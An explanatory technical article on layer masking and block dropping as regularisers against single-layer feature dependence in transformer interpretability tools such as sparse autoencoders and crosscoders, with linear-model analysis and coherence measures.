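# Regularisers that discourage reliance on features confined to a single layer

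## Background: layers, features and dependence on a single layer

A neural network computes in stages, called layers, each of which revises the output of the stages before it. A regulariser is any addition to training that steers a model towards some solutions over others that fit the training data about equally well. Regularisers that discourage reliance on single-layer features randomly remove or disturb whole layers during training. This favours solutions that draw on several layers, because anything that relies on one layer fails whenever that layer is missing.

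Researchers remove layers in this way both when they train a large network and when they train a small network to read the large one's internal activations (the numbers that each layer produces for a given input). Most of what follows defines terms for reading activations, which needs more vocabulary.

### Layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the token's vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream. They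 treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all layers exchange information.

With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out a rescaling step, the rule is

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll this recursion to show that the stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Information that one layer writes therefore stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that neighbouring layers have similar vectors, and more so in larger models.

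Information in the residual stream may last through the whole network or only a few layers, because many components share the stream's limited dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. They also report hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by reading information and writing its negative.

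### Features

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, require only that most people would recognise the property. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the structure in the activations must both predict the concept and causally affect how the model expresses it.

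Features rarely correspond to single neurons. In the early layers of the small models that Gurnee and colleagues examined, one neuron typically responds to many unrelated word sequences, and a compound such as "social security" shows up only in the joint activity of several neurons. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it is why finding features takes special tools.

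Features differ in how many layers they depend on. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained a set of feature detectors on eight consecutive layers from the middle of Gemma2-2B, a small Google language model with 26 layers. One detector fires on digits and depends almost wholly on one of the eight layers, and deleting any of the other seven from its input hardly changes its activation. Another fires on "Philadelphia", "Pennsylvania", "Maryland" and "Florida", and depends almost evenly on all eight. Demou and colleagues call a feature local if it belongs to one layer or a narrow band of adjacent ones, and global if several layers build it jointly or it persists across many.

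The detector in the digit example depends on one layer, but it helps to reconstruct most of the eight, so the network probably carries information about digits at several layers. Knowing whether a detector relies on one layer therefore does not settle whether the feature is local in the network, or vice versa.

### Sparse autoencoders

Detectors of this kind come from a family of methods that starts with the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a few active units from a large dictionary. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

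$$z = \mathcal{S}\big(\text{ReLU}(E^\top x + b^{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = D z + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder $E$ turns $x$ into a code $z$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $\mathcal{S}$ keeps only the largest of the rest. The decoder $D$ rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$, and training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Older versions omit $\mathcal{S}$ and instead penalise the total size of $z$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, meant to stand for one feature, and the matching column of $D$ is the direction the latent contributes. For the middle layers of a transformer, Barez and colleagues give the standard number of latents as four to eight times the number of entries in $x$. Where the method fixes the number of active latents, reported values commonly range from 32 to 150.

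*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models. The method had mixed success on MLP activations, where many latents never fired, but it still found many features that were easier to interpret than the neurons. However, two training runs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their features, according to Barez and colleagues, who advise treating an SAE's output as one of several valid approximate decompositions.

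An SAE also covers only one layer, so a feature that persists across layers is duplicated in several SAEs. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical network in which two features run through five layers and combine into another feature that is present in the last three. Training a separate SAE on each layer would produce thirteen features, five for each of the originals and three for the combination. Most of the causal arrows between them would link a feature to its own duplicate one layer later. An analyst could try to match the duplicates afterwards, but the randomness of SAE training makes that hard.

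### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues therefore proposed the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads several layers at once into one shared set of latents and reconstructs all those layers. In their hypothetical case an ideal crosscoder would report three features. With $x_\ell$ for the activations at layer $\ell$ and $L$ for the number of layers, Demou and colleagues write it as

$$z = \mathcal{S}\Big(\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} E_\ell^\top x_\ell + b^{\text{enc}}\Big)\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = D_\ell z + b_\ell^{\text{dec}}.$$

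Every layer has its own encoder $E_\ell$. The crosscoder sums what the encoders produce, and the sum becomes one sparse code. Every layer also has its own decoder $D_\ell$, which rebuilds that layer from the shared code. Training minimises the reconstruction error averaged over layers and over tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\,\|x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell\|^2 .$$

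The original crosscoder reconstructs the same layers it takes as input. Its loss sums the reconstruction error over layers and adds a sparsity penalty that weights each latent's activation by the total length of its decoder vectors. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this version "acausal". Some variants instead predict later layers from earlier ones.

A crosscoder lets a feature have a different direction at each layer. It counts as the same feature because it fires on the same inputs. Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents' directions drift substantially from layer to layer, even where the latent remains strong, so this freedom is useful.

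Their note, which they describe as a preliminary update, contains the first measurements of how crosscoder latents spread across layers. They trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss, which indicates that the layers share a lot of structure. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach a given loss. For 50 random latents, they also plotted the length of the decoder vector (the weight norm) at every layer. Most latents peaked at one layer and faded on either side. The fading was sudden in some latents but more often gradual, and many kept substantial weight across most or all of the network.

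Lindsey and colleagues also tried a windowed variant, called "convolutional", where each latent may read and write only a fixed run of $K$ neighbouring layers. They hoped to keep most of the benefit with less computation, but the loss changed fairly steadily as $K$ went from one layer to all of them, and no window size offered a clearly better trade-off. The window limits how far each latent can spread across layers, whereas the regularisers discussed here discourage reliance on features confined to a single layer.

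Decoder weight norms are weaker evidence than they seem that crosscoders find features spanning several layers, because they describe which layers a latent writes to, and the encoder may take its information from elsewhere. The residual stream carries much the same content through neighbouring layers, so a latent can read one layer and still help to reconstruct all of them. The reconstruction error has no term for how many layers the code came from. When Demou and colleagues removed layers from the input one at a time, they found that the latents of standard crosscoders depended on only about two of eight layers on average.

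### Why single-layer dependence might matter

Interpretability researchers train crosscoders to find features that span layers, but a crosscoder may fail to do this without any outward sign. A standard crosscoder has as many parameters as a stack of separate SAEs, one per layer. If its latents mostly read one or two layers each, its users may end up with a collection of local features that share a numbering and have weight norms that make them look as if they span layers.

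Relying on a single layer can make a predictor fragile when the underlying model changes. Suppose that a classifier reads twelve layers of a language model to flag abusive text, and that training has put nearly all of its weight on layer 9. If the developer then trains the language model further on new data and the activations at layer 9 shift, the classifier may fail even though layers 8 and 10 still carry the information it needs. A classifier with its weight spread across the layers would lose only part of its evidence. How often such failures occur has to be measured, and depends on whether a change to the model disturbs one layer or many. Layers that feed one another may well shift together, in which case spreading the weight would help much less.

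There is also a case for leaving local features alone, because networks do different work at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues found word sequences represented in early layers, while neurons for broader context, such as whether a text is Python code, were mostly in the middle layers. Demou and colleagues themselves cite earlier work that locates particular facts in neurons at identifiable layers.

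Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on the vectors from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over ten million tokens, latents tended to be active at several layers. On a single prompt, a much larger share were active at only one layer, and that layer could change with the token. Part of this may be an artefact, because an SAE of this design detects a feature only while its direction stays the same. A feature that rotates with depth would therefore appear as a series of different latents, each active over only a short range of layers. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this by translating the layers into more similar coordinates, and still found the same pattern.

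If some features really are local to one layer, a regulariser that suppresses them may hide a real property of the network. A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and those that training pushes towards global features are not available for local ones. Someone who looked only at the resulting dictionary would conclude that the network is more uniform across depth than it is. This matters less for a classifier, whose users want correct answers and do not care which layer the evidence comes from, unless the decisive evidence exists at only one layer.

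### Two ways of removing layers at random

The regularisers descend from two older techniques. One is dropout, which sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each training step and uses all of them after training. A network that stores information in a single unit will often fail when that unit is dropped, so training favours solutions that spread the information over several units.

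An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input through an intermediate code. A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged copy of the input, for example with some entries deleted, and has to produce the original. Copying would reproduce the damage, so the code has to capture how the parts of the input relate.

Layer masking applies both ideas to a reading module, which is any trained component that takes activations from several layers as input, such as a crosscoder or a classifier. In the crosscoder of Demou and colleagues, each layer's activations $x_\ell$ are set to zero with masking probability $p$, independently for each token. The crosscoder must still reconstruct every layer, including the masked ones, so a latent that depends on one layer causes an error that grows with $p$.

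Block dropping skips whole layers at random during training. When layer $\ell$ is skipped, the residual stream passes it unchanged, so $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}$. The best-known forms are stochastic depth, from image recognition, and LayerDrop, for transformers.

| | Layer masking | Block dropping |
|---|---|---|
| Removed at random | A layer's activations, from the input of the reading module | A layer's computation, from the network |
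| Trained | The reading module; the network under study stays fixed and intact | The network itself |
| Hoped for | Latents or predictions that draw on several layers | A network that generalises better and still works when layers are missing |

Under layer masking, the network has already run in full, so whatever the masked layer wrote to the residual stream is still present in later layers' activations, and the reading module can learn to recover it from them. Under block dropping, the skipped layer writes nothing, and every later layer receives an altered stream. A result about masked crosscoders is therefore not evidence that block dropping makes a network's own features less local. A network's tolerance of missing layers also does not show that a tool reading its activations will draw on more than one layer.

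## Mathematical analysis: what random layer removal penalises

In a small linear model, layer masking penalises a signal even when it is spread over several layers. Spreading the signal over eight layers reduces the penalty to about an eighth. Demou and colleagues claim that masking penalises only latents that depend on a single layer, which is too strong for this model. The model also helps to show when masking has no effect and when it favours the wrong solution.

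### The expected error under masking

Suppose that a reading module predicts a number $y$ by adding up contributions $a_1, \dots, a_L$, one from each of $L$ layers. Training masks each layer independently with probability $p$ and keeps it with probability $q = 1 - p$. With $m_\ell = 1$ for a kept layer and $m_\ell = 0$ for a masked one, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m_\ell\, a_\ell .$$

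Each $m_\ell$ has mean $q$ and variance $pq$. Because the masks are independent, the variances add. The prediction therefore has mean $qA$, where $A = \sum_\ell a_\ell$ is the total contribution, and variance $pq\sum_\ell a_\ell^2$. The expected squared error is the squared distance between the mean and the target, plus the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}(y - \hat{y})^2 = (y - qA)^2 + pq\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_\ell^2 .$$

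The first term depends only on the total, not on which layers supply it. The second term is the regulariser. For a fixed total, its sum of squares is smallest when all layers contribute equally and, if no contribution is negative, largest when one layer supplies everything.

Consider an example with eight layers, a masking probability of 0.05 and a target of 8. If one layer supplies all 8, the first term is $(8 - 7.6)^2 = 0.16$ and the second is $0.0475 \times 64 = 3.04$, for a total of 3.20. Direct calculation gives the same total, because the module loses the whole signal in 5% of cases, each with a squared error of 64, and $0.05 \times 64 = 3.20$. If all eight layers supply 1 each, the first term is still 0.16 but the second drops to $0.0475 \times 8 = 0.38$, for a total of 0.54. Without masking, both solutions fit perfectly and have the same loss.

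The module can do slightly better than 1 per layer by making each contribution a little larger, which compensates for the layers that go missing. Setting the derivative with respect to each $a_\ell$ to zero gives $p\,a_\ell = y - qA$. The right-hand side is the same for every layer, so the best contributions are equal. Solving for them gives

$$a_\ell = \frac{y}{qL + p}, \qquad \text{lowest expected error} = \frac{p\,y^2}{qL + p}.$$

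| Layers that carry the same signal | Best contribution per layer | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 4.10 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.42 |

Spreading a feature from one layer to two reduces the penalty by 1.56, while spreading it from four to eight reduces it by only 0.41. Masking at this rate therefore strongly discourages confining a feature to one layer but gives little incentive to use all eight.

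Raising $p$ increases both penalties. When $p$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the single-layer penalty rises from 12.8 to 32 and the eight-layer penalty from 1.94 to 7.11. The gap widens until $p = \sqrt{L}/(1+\sqrt{L})$, about 0.74 for eight layers. Beyond that it narrows, because so few layers survive that spreading the signal no longer protects it. Demou and colleagues describe $p$ as the setting that controls how strongly masking suppresses localised features. In this model that is true only up to the turning point, although the 0.05 they use is far below it.

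### Signals that only one layer carries

If only layer 3 carries information about $y$, the module cannot spread its prediction across layers. The formula with $L = 1$ gives a best contribution of $y$ and an expected error of $py^2$, or 3.20 in the example. The module therefore learns the same solution as it would without masking, and masking only adds an error that training cannot reduce.

This extra error can still matter where features compete for a limited number of latents. Leaving the signal out gives an error of 64. At $p = 0.05$, a latent for the single-layer signal removes 95% of that error, and a latent for a signal present in all eight layers removes 99.3%. A difference this small would affect the choice only between features of nearly equal value. At $p = 0.5$, the shares are 50% and 89%, and a dictionary of fixed size could lose many single-layer features.

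Often the other layers do carry the signal, but less cleanly. Let layer 1 hold $y$ exactly and layer 2 hold $y$ plus independent noise with variance $n$. If the module multiplies the two by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the lowest expected error comes at

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = \frac{p\,y^2}{p\,y^2 + n}.$$

Without masking, the ratio is zero and the module gives the noisy copy no weight. With $p = 0.05$, $y = 8$ and $n = 16$, the noisy layer gets one sixth of the clean layer's weight, and the expected training error falls from 3.20 to 2.76. After training, with both layers present, the module's expected squared error is about 0.33, compared with zero for a module trained without masking. Masking therefore reduces accuracy somewhat when no layer is missing, and is worthwhile only if layers fail or shift in use.

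Masking most heavily penalises contributions that cancel. For example, a module that reads the residual stream after layers 8 and 9 can isolate what layer 9 added only by subtracting the layer 8 vector from the layer 9 vector. If the two contributions are $+20$ and $-12$, they total 8, but the expected error is 26.0, about eight times that of reading a single layer. Masking therefore imposes an especially large penalty when a module reading the stream relies on what one layer added, which is about as local as a feature can be.

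### How many layers go missing

With eight layers and $p = 0.05$, the chance that training masks no layers is $0.95^8$, or about 0.66. The chance that it masks exactly one is $8 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^7$, or about 0.28, and the chance that it masks two or more is about 0.06. Because each token gets its own mask, roughly a third of tokens are missing at least one layer. When a given layer is missing, the other seven are all present 70% of the time. The module therefore mostly learns to work with one layer missing and gets little training with several missing.

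*Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a much higher drop rate, 0.95, to train an image decoder on random subsets of 23 layers. At that rate, about 31% of independent draws would remove every layer, so the method conditions on keeping at least one. Slightly more than half of the remaining subsets contain a single layer. The decoder therefore has to work from almost any layer alone, which is much harder than coping with one missing layer in eight. With so few layers left, how the module rescales its input also matters a great deal.

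### Keeping the input at a constant scale

Demou and colleagues set masked activations to zero and leave the rest unchanged, so the total reaching the encoder is smaller on average in training than in use. In the best eight-layer solution at $p = 0.05$, the contributions add up to 8.37, so the module overshoots its target of 8 when every layer is present. At $p = 0.5$ they add up to 14.2. A single-layer solution does not overshoot, because its best contribution is exactly 8.

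Standard dropout avoids most of this by dividing the surviving inputs by $q$, which keeps the average input the same in training and in use. The variance becomes $(p/q)\sum_\ell a_\ell^2$, so the preference for even contributions remains. Training can reach the same lowest expected error as before, because the division only rescales each $a_\ell$. But in use, with no layer missing, the best eight-layer solution at $p = 0.05$ now falls short of 8 by only 0.05.

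Division by the number of kept layers goes further, because it corrects for the particular mask and not just for the average one. If $S$ is the set of kept layers, the module uses the average of the layers in $S$. Du and colleagues prove that the expected value of this average equals the average over all layers, for every input, and they derive from it a quadratic penalty for linear decoders. In the notation used here, the surviving total is multiplied by $L/|S|$ and the variance is

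$$c\,\Big(L\sum_{\ell} a_\ell^2 - A^2\Big), \qquad c = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L - |S|}{|S|\,(L-1)}\right].$$

For eight layers at $p = 0.05$, $c$ is about 0.0087. The expression in brackets is zero when all contributions are equal, so an even spread is not penalised.

| Treatment of the surviving layers | One layer supplies 8 | Eight layers supply 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 3.20 | 0.54 |
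| Divided by $q$ | 3.37 | 0.42 |
| Averaged over the kept layers | 3.88 | 0 |

The single-layer solution gets worse under averaging because removing any other layer now increases the contribution of the layer it relies on. Making that contribution smaller reduces the value slightly, from 3.88 to 3.66.

Some reading modules instead learn a score for each layer and use a function called the softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. After masking, they divide the remaining weights by their sum so that they again add up to 1. With equal scores, this is the same as averaging over the kept layers, but with unequal scores the effect can be quite different. Suppose that layer 1 has weight 0.93, the other seven layers have weight 0.01 each, and every layer carries the value 8. When layer 1 is masked, each of the other weights rises to one seventh and the prediction is still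 8. Masking therefore adds no penalty here and does not make the weights more even. It adds a penalty only when the layers carry different values.

Du and colleagues show in an appendix lemma that, for a linear module with squared error, layer weights drawn at random, independently of the input, affect training only through their averages and the average products of pairs of weights. This should cover renormalised softmax weights as long as the scores are fixed parameters. It does not cover modules that compute the scores from the input, as attention does, because the weights are then correlated with what they multiply.

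### From damaged inputs to a penalty on sensitivity

Layer masking takes its training scheme from the denoising autoencoder. *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2008) proposed learning representations that are robust to partial corruption of the input. Larochelle's lecture slides, *Denoising autoencoder*, describe corrupting the input by setting a random subset of it to zero or by adding Gaussian noise. In *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (2010), Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues built deep networks from layers that each learn to denoise separately.

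Layer masking penalises single-layer latents only if the training loss compares the reconstruction with the full, unmasked input. If the loss skipped the masked layers, a latent that read from and wrote to only layer 3 would cause no error when layer 3 was masked, so it would not be penalised.

To penalise dependence on one source of information, training has to remove the whole source. If eight units in the same layer supply 1 each, dropping them independently at a rate of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.54, the same as for eight separate layers, so unit-level dropout does not encourage the model to use other layers. Researchers removed whole sources in work on sound and video before anyone applied the idea to layers. In one scheme, an autoencoder receives only video for a third of its training data, only audio for another third and both for the rest, and always has to reconstruct both. Video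 and sound differ far more than neighbouring layers do, so the autoencoder cannot reconstruct a missing source by copying from a near-duplicate.

The link between noise and regularisation is older still. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, adds a small random vector $\xi$ to the input $x$ of a network with outputs $y_k(x)$ and expands the outputs to second order in $\xi$. The noise has zero mean, variance $\eta^2$ on every input and no correlation between inputs. Averaging over it removes the first-order terms of the expansion and leaves the ordinary squared error plus $\eta^2$ times two further terms. One contains the squared slopes of the outputs, and the other contains the network's error multiplied by its second derivatives. At the minimum the network's output is close to the average target for each input, so the part with second derivatives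 disappears to this order. Training with noise is then equivalent to adding $\eta^2$ times

$$\frac{1}{2}\int \sum_k \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 p(x)\,dx .$$

This is a Tikhonov regulariser, which penalises how steeply the output responds to each input. Because it sums the squares of these slopes, it also favours many moderate sensitivities over a single large one when the inputs carry the same information.

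Demou and colleagues cite this result in support of layer masking, but the result assumes small, uncorrelated noise with zero mean. Masking removes an entire activation vector, so the noise is not small, and all entries of a layer vanish together, so it is correlated. Its mean is zero only if the module rescales what is left. The linear model above gives a similar penalty without assuming small noise, but only because it is linear. For a non-linear module, Bishop's formula describes the effect of masking only roughly, at best.

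### Dropout as a quadratic penalty

Srivastava and colleagues introduced dropout in 2014 to break up co-adaptation, in which a neuron is useful only in combination with particular others (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018, *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*). Theorists have since derived penalties that have the same effect as dropout in simple models.

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, study generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. Let $x_{ij}$ be the value of input $j$ in example $i$, $\beta_j$ its weight and $\delta$ the dropout probability, with surviving inputs divided by $1 - \delta$. They find that dropout adds a penalty that does not depend on the labels, and they approximate it by

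$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_i A''(x_i\cdot\beta)\sum_j x_{ij}^2\,\beta_j^2 .$$

Input $j$ contributes $x_{ij}\beta_j$ to the prediction for example $i$, so the inner sum adds up the squared contributions from the layer model. The factor $A''$ is the variance of the response. In linear regression, it is always 1 and the formula is exact.

When training masks whole layers, the penalty squares each layer's total contribution rather than each unit's. If two units in one layer contribute $+5$ and $-4$, dropout on units gives a sum of squares of 41, while masking the layer gives 1. A layer that contributes 8 through one unit incurs the same penalty as a layer that contributes 8 through many. The penalty therefore depends on how contributions are divided between layers, not on how they are divided within a layer.

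In logistic regression, $A''$ equals $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the predicted probability of the positive class, so it approaches zero as the model becomes confident. Wager and colleagues conclude that dropout only lightly penalises inputs that are rare but highly informative. Such an input adds nothing to the penalty when it is zero, and little when it is active and the prediction is confident. They tested this in a simulation with 50 useful inputs, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless inputs that were always active. On test examples with an active useful input, accuracy was 0.73 with dropout and 0.66 with an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Over all examples, the accuracies were 0.55 and 0.53.

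The same should hold for a classifier that reads several layers. If one layer alone contains a rare but decisive sign of abusive text, masking may penalise dependence on that layer quite lightly, though the formula understates the true penalty for very confident predictions. Wager and colleagues add that dropout favours such an input only if it works together with others to produce a confident prediction, which is in some tension with the idea that dropout simply breaks up co-adaptation.

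### Why dropout equalises hidden units, and why layers differ

Mianjy and colleagues prove a stronger result for a network with one hidden layer and no non-linearity. The network computes $UV^\top x$, and hidden unit $i$ has incoming weights $v_i$ and outgoing weights $u_i$. Dropout keeps each unit with probability $\theta$ and divides by $\theta$. For inputs whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, training minimises the ordinary squared error plus

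$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{r}\|u_i\|^2\,\|v_i\|^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\theta}{\theta},$$

with $r$ for the number of hidden units. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least $\frac{\lambda}{r}\big(\sum_i \|u_i\|\|v_i\|\big)^2$, and it reaches that bound only if the product $\|u_i\|\|v_i\|$ is the same for every unit. Mianjy and colleagues then show that any function such a network can compute has a version with equalised units. A network at the global minimum must therefore be equalised, with many units of limited influence and no dominant ones.

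The last step does not carry over to layer masking. A network can redistribute work among its hidden units because training sets both their incoming and outgoing weights. A reading module receives the layers as they are, so it cannot move information from layer 3 to layer 5. There is pressure towards equal contributions in both cases, but a reading module can equalise them only as far as the layers already share the signal.

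The pressure to spread contributions evenly across layers also depends on the masking probability being fixed. In some forms of dropout, the rate for each input adapts to the size of its weight. *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) shows that such methods are equivalent to penalties that grow more slowly than the square. These penalties do not necessarily favour an even spread. If the penalty is the absolute value, it totals 8 for either one contribution of 8 or eight contributions of 1. If it is the square root, it is 2.83 for the single contribution and 8 in total for the eight. A scheme that learned to mask the layers with the largest weights less often could therefore encourage the reliance on a single layer that it was meant to prevent.

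### The argument from coding theory

Adding redundancy to a message lets the receiver restore information lost in a noisy channel. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats a network with dropout as such a channel. Let $C$ be the amount of information that a layer can carry without noise, $D$ the dropout rate and $N$ the number of successive dropout layers. A code with no redundancy loses a fraction $D$ at every layer, so about $C(1-D)^N$ gets through. With error correction, each layer can repair the damage before passing the information on, and the network can transmit about $C(1-D)$ however deep it is. With ten dropout layers at a rate of 0.2, this is about 80% of the original capacity with error correction and 11% without redundancy.

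The proof compares dropout with an erasure channel, which delivers each symbol intact or replaces it with an error mark. Dropout is slightly worse because a zero could be a deleted value or a real zero. A code can avoid this ambiguity by never using zero, and the loss from giving up one value becomes negligible when each neuron can take many values. The theorem assumes that the neurons are independent and that dropout acts on each one separately.

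Layer masking fits this picture only loosely. All the neurons in a layer are masked together, so the unit of erasure is the layer, and a module usually has only a handful of them. A reading module also applies the mask only once, at its input, so losses can't build up over a sequence of noisy steps. More importantly, the module has no control over the code, because the network computes its activations before the mask is drawn. The module can only use any redundancy those activations already contain. The argument fits block dropping better, because there the network itself trains under the noise and can change how it stores information.

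Coding theory also does not guarantee that redundant representations are easier to understand. The simplest redundant code repeats each message, which would correspond to a feature that appears separately at several layers. More efficient codes mix messages. Three layers could hold the values $u$, $v$ and $u + v$, and any two of them would suffice to recover both values, but the third layer would represent neither value on its own. Marshall and Kirchner expect noise to discourage codes in which each neuron has a single meaning, and they leave open whether it makes a whole layer easier to interpret; their measurements on trained networks are relevant to that question. Demou and colleagues cite them for the claim that noise produces redundancy. The argument supports that claim but does not show that the redundant features will be meaningful.

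### Thresholds and sparsifiers

A crosscoder's sparsifier (the step that keeps only the strongest latents) can remove a latent altogether when a layer is masked, whereas the linear model assumes that losing one of eight equal contributions reduces the output by only one eighth. Suppose a latent receives 1 from each of eight layers and the sparsifier keeps it only if the sum exceeds some cutoff. With a cutoff of 7.5, masking any layer removes the latent, and the expected error is 21.5. The expected error falls to 3.94 with a cutoff of 6.5 and to 0.86 with a cutoff of 5.5. For a latent that receives all 8 from one layer, it is 3.20 in each case. Spreading therefore lowers the expected error here only if the latent can lose two layers and stay active.

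During training, BatchTopK, the sparsifier that Demou and colleagues use, keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens instead of applying a fixed cutoff of this kind. Each token has its own mask, so latents from a token with missing layers compete with latents from tokens with no missing layers. Latents spread across layers are then less likely to be kept, because the missing layers shrink their sums. Latents that read only a surviving layer are unaffected. How often this changes which latents stay active depends on how far they usually are from the cutoff.

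Sparsifiers may also prevent a latent that relies on one layer from coming to use several. In the linear model, if layer 1 supplies all 8, the expected gradient on layer 2's contribution is $-2pqy$, or $-0.76$, which pushes that contribution up. This gradient comes entirely from steps that mask layer 1 and keep layer 2. In a crosscoder, masking layer 1 removes the latent's entire input, so the ReLU or the sparsifier sets the latent to zero, and a latent at zero normally receives no gradient. A latent that depends wholly on one layer could therefore stay that way throughout training, even though a solution with lower error exists. Masking would work better on latents that already draw a little on other layers.

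Random layer removal penalises features that need different information from two layers more than it penalises local ones. If a latent should fire only when layer 3 supplies one piece of evidence and layer 6 another, removing either layer stops it from firing. At $p = 0.05$ this happens in 9.75% of cases and gives an expected error of 6.24, almost twice that of a single-layer latent. The penalty may be lower in a residual stream, because both pieces of evidence may still be present at some later layer. Still, among the features that Demou and colleagues call global, masking clearly favours only those that persist across layers, not those that several layers build jointly.

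Du and colleagues note that the exact penalty no longer holds for a non-linear decoder, because the decoder's average output can change even when its average input stays the same. They use the linear results as intuition about the mechanism and rely on experiments for everything else.

### Skipped blocks

Block dropping departs from the linear model in a different way, because skipping one block changes what every later block computes. Suppose a network turns the number 1 into 9, using blocks that each multiply the running value by some factor, and training skips each block with probability 0.05. A single block that multiplies by 9 has an expected squared error of 3.20, as before. Splitting the multiplication between two blocks that each multiply by 3 raises the expected error to 3.58, because skipping either one leaves a value of 3. With eight blocks that each multiply by about 1.32, the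 expected error is 2.20, which is better than one block but four times the 0.54 for eight contributions that add up.

Real transformer blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, which brings them closer to the additive case, but each output still depends on earlier blocks. The benefit of spreading a feature across layers therefore depends on how much later blocks rely on earlier ones. But unlike a reading module, the network can learn to compute the same thing in several places or to make its blocks less dependent on each other.

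### Strongly correlated layers

Neighbouring layers of a residual stream are similar, so the penalty is easy to keep low when a module does not rescale its input. A latent can read the same information from layers 8, 9 and 10, and its expected error falls as if it had three separate sources. It will then seem to depend on several layers, although one of them already contains everything it has learned.

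Du and colleagues show that if the kept layers are averaged, the penalty applies only to directions in which the layers differ. If all layers carried identical vectors, masking would change nothing. Averaging therefore discourages a module from responding to whatever varies between layers, whereas leaving the kept layers unscaled encourages it to gather many copies of a signal.

Masking also offers less protection if later changes to the network disturb neighbouring layers together, because the layers' failures are then correlated. If the eight layers failed in two groups of four, a module with its signal spread evenly would have only two independent sources, and the lowest expected error at a failure rate of 0.05 would be 1.64 instead of 0.42. A developer who expects such failures could mask neighbouring layers as a group, so that training penalises dependence on the whole group.

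## Measurement: how dependence on a single layer is detected

The linear model predicts that masking spreads a latent's inputs over several layers. To check this in a trained module, researchers need a measure of how evenly each latent depends on the layers it reads. Demou and colleagues calculate one such measure, norm coherence, from the crosscoder's weights, and another, functional coherence, by removing layers from its input.

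### Norm coherence and functional coherence

Let $\|d_{i,\ell}\|$ be the length of latent $i$'s decoder vector at layer $\ell$. Demou and colleagues define norm coherence as

$$c_i^{\text{n}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \|d_{i,\ell}\|}{\max_{\ell} \|d_{i,\ell}\|}.$$

Norm coherence equals 1 if the latent writes to one layer only, and $L$ if its decoder vectors have the same length at all $L$ layers. It needs no data, but it describes only where a latent writes, and it depends on the scale of the activations. If activations grow steadily and are twice as large at layer 8 as at layer 1, a latent that contributes the same share at every layer has a norm coherence of 6, not 8.

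Functional coherence measures what a latent reads. Let $z_i(x)$ be the latent's activation with all layers present, and $z_i(M_\ell x)$ its activation with layer $\ell$ set to zero. The average relative change and the score are

$$r_{i,\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(M_\ell x)}{z_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|, \qquad c_i^{\text{f}} = \frac{\sum_\ell r_{i,\ell}}{\max_\ell r_{i,\ell}}.$$

This score also runs from 1 to $L$. Demou and colleagues use 10 million held-out tokens. They run the crosscoder once on the intact activations and once more for each layer with that layer's activations set to zero, which makes nine passes for eight layers. The language model runs only once, because zeroing a layer changes only the crosscoder's input.

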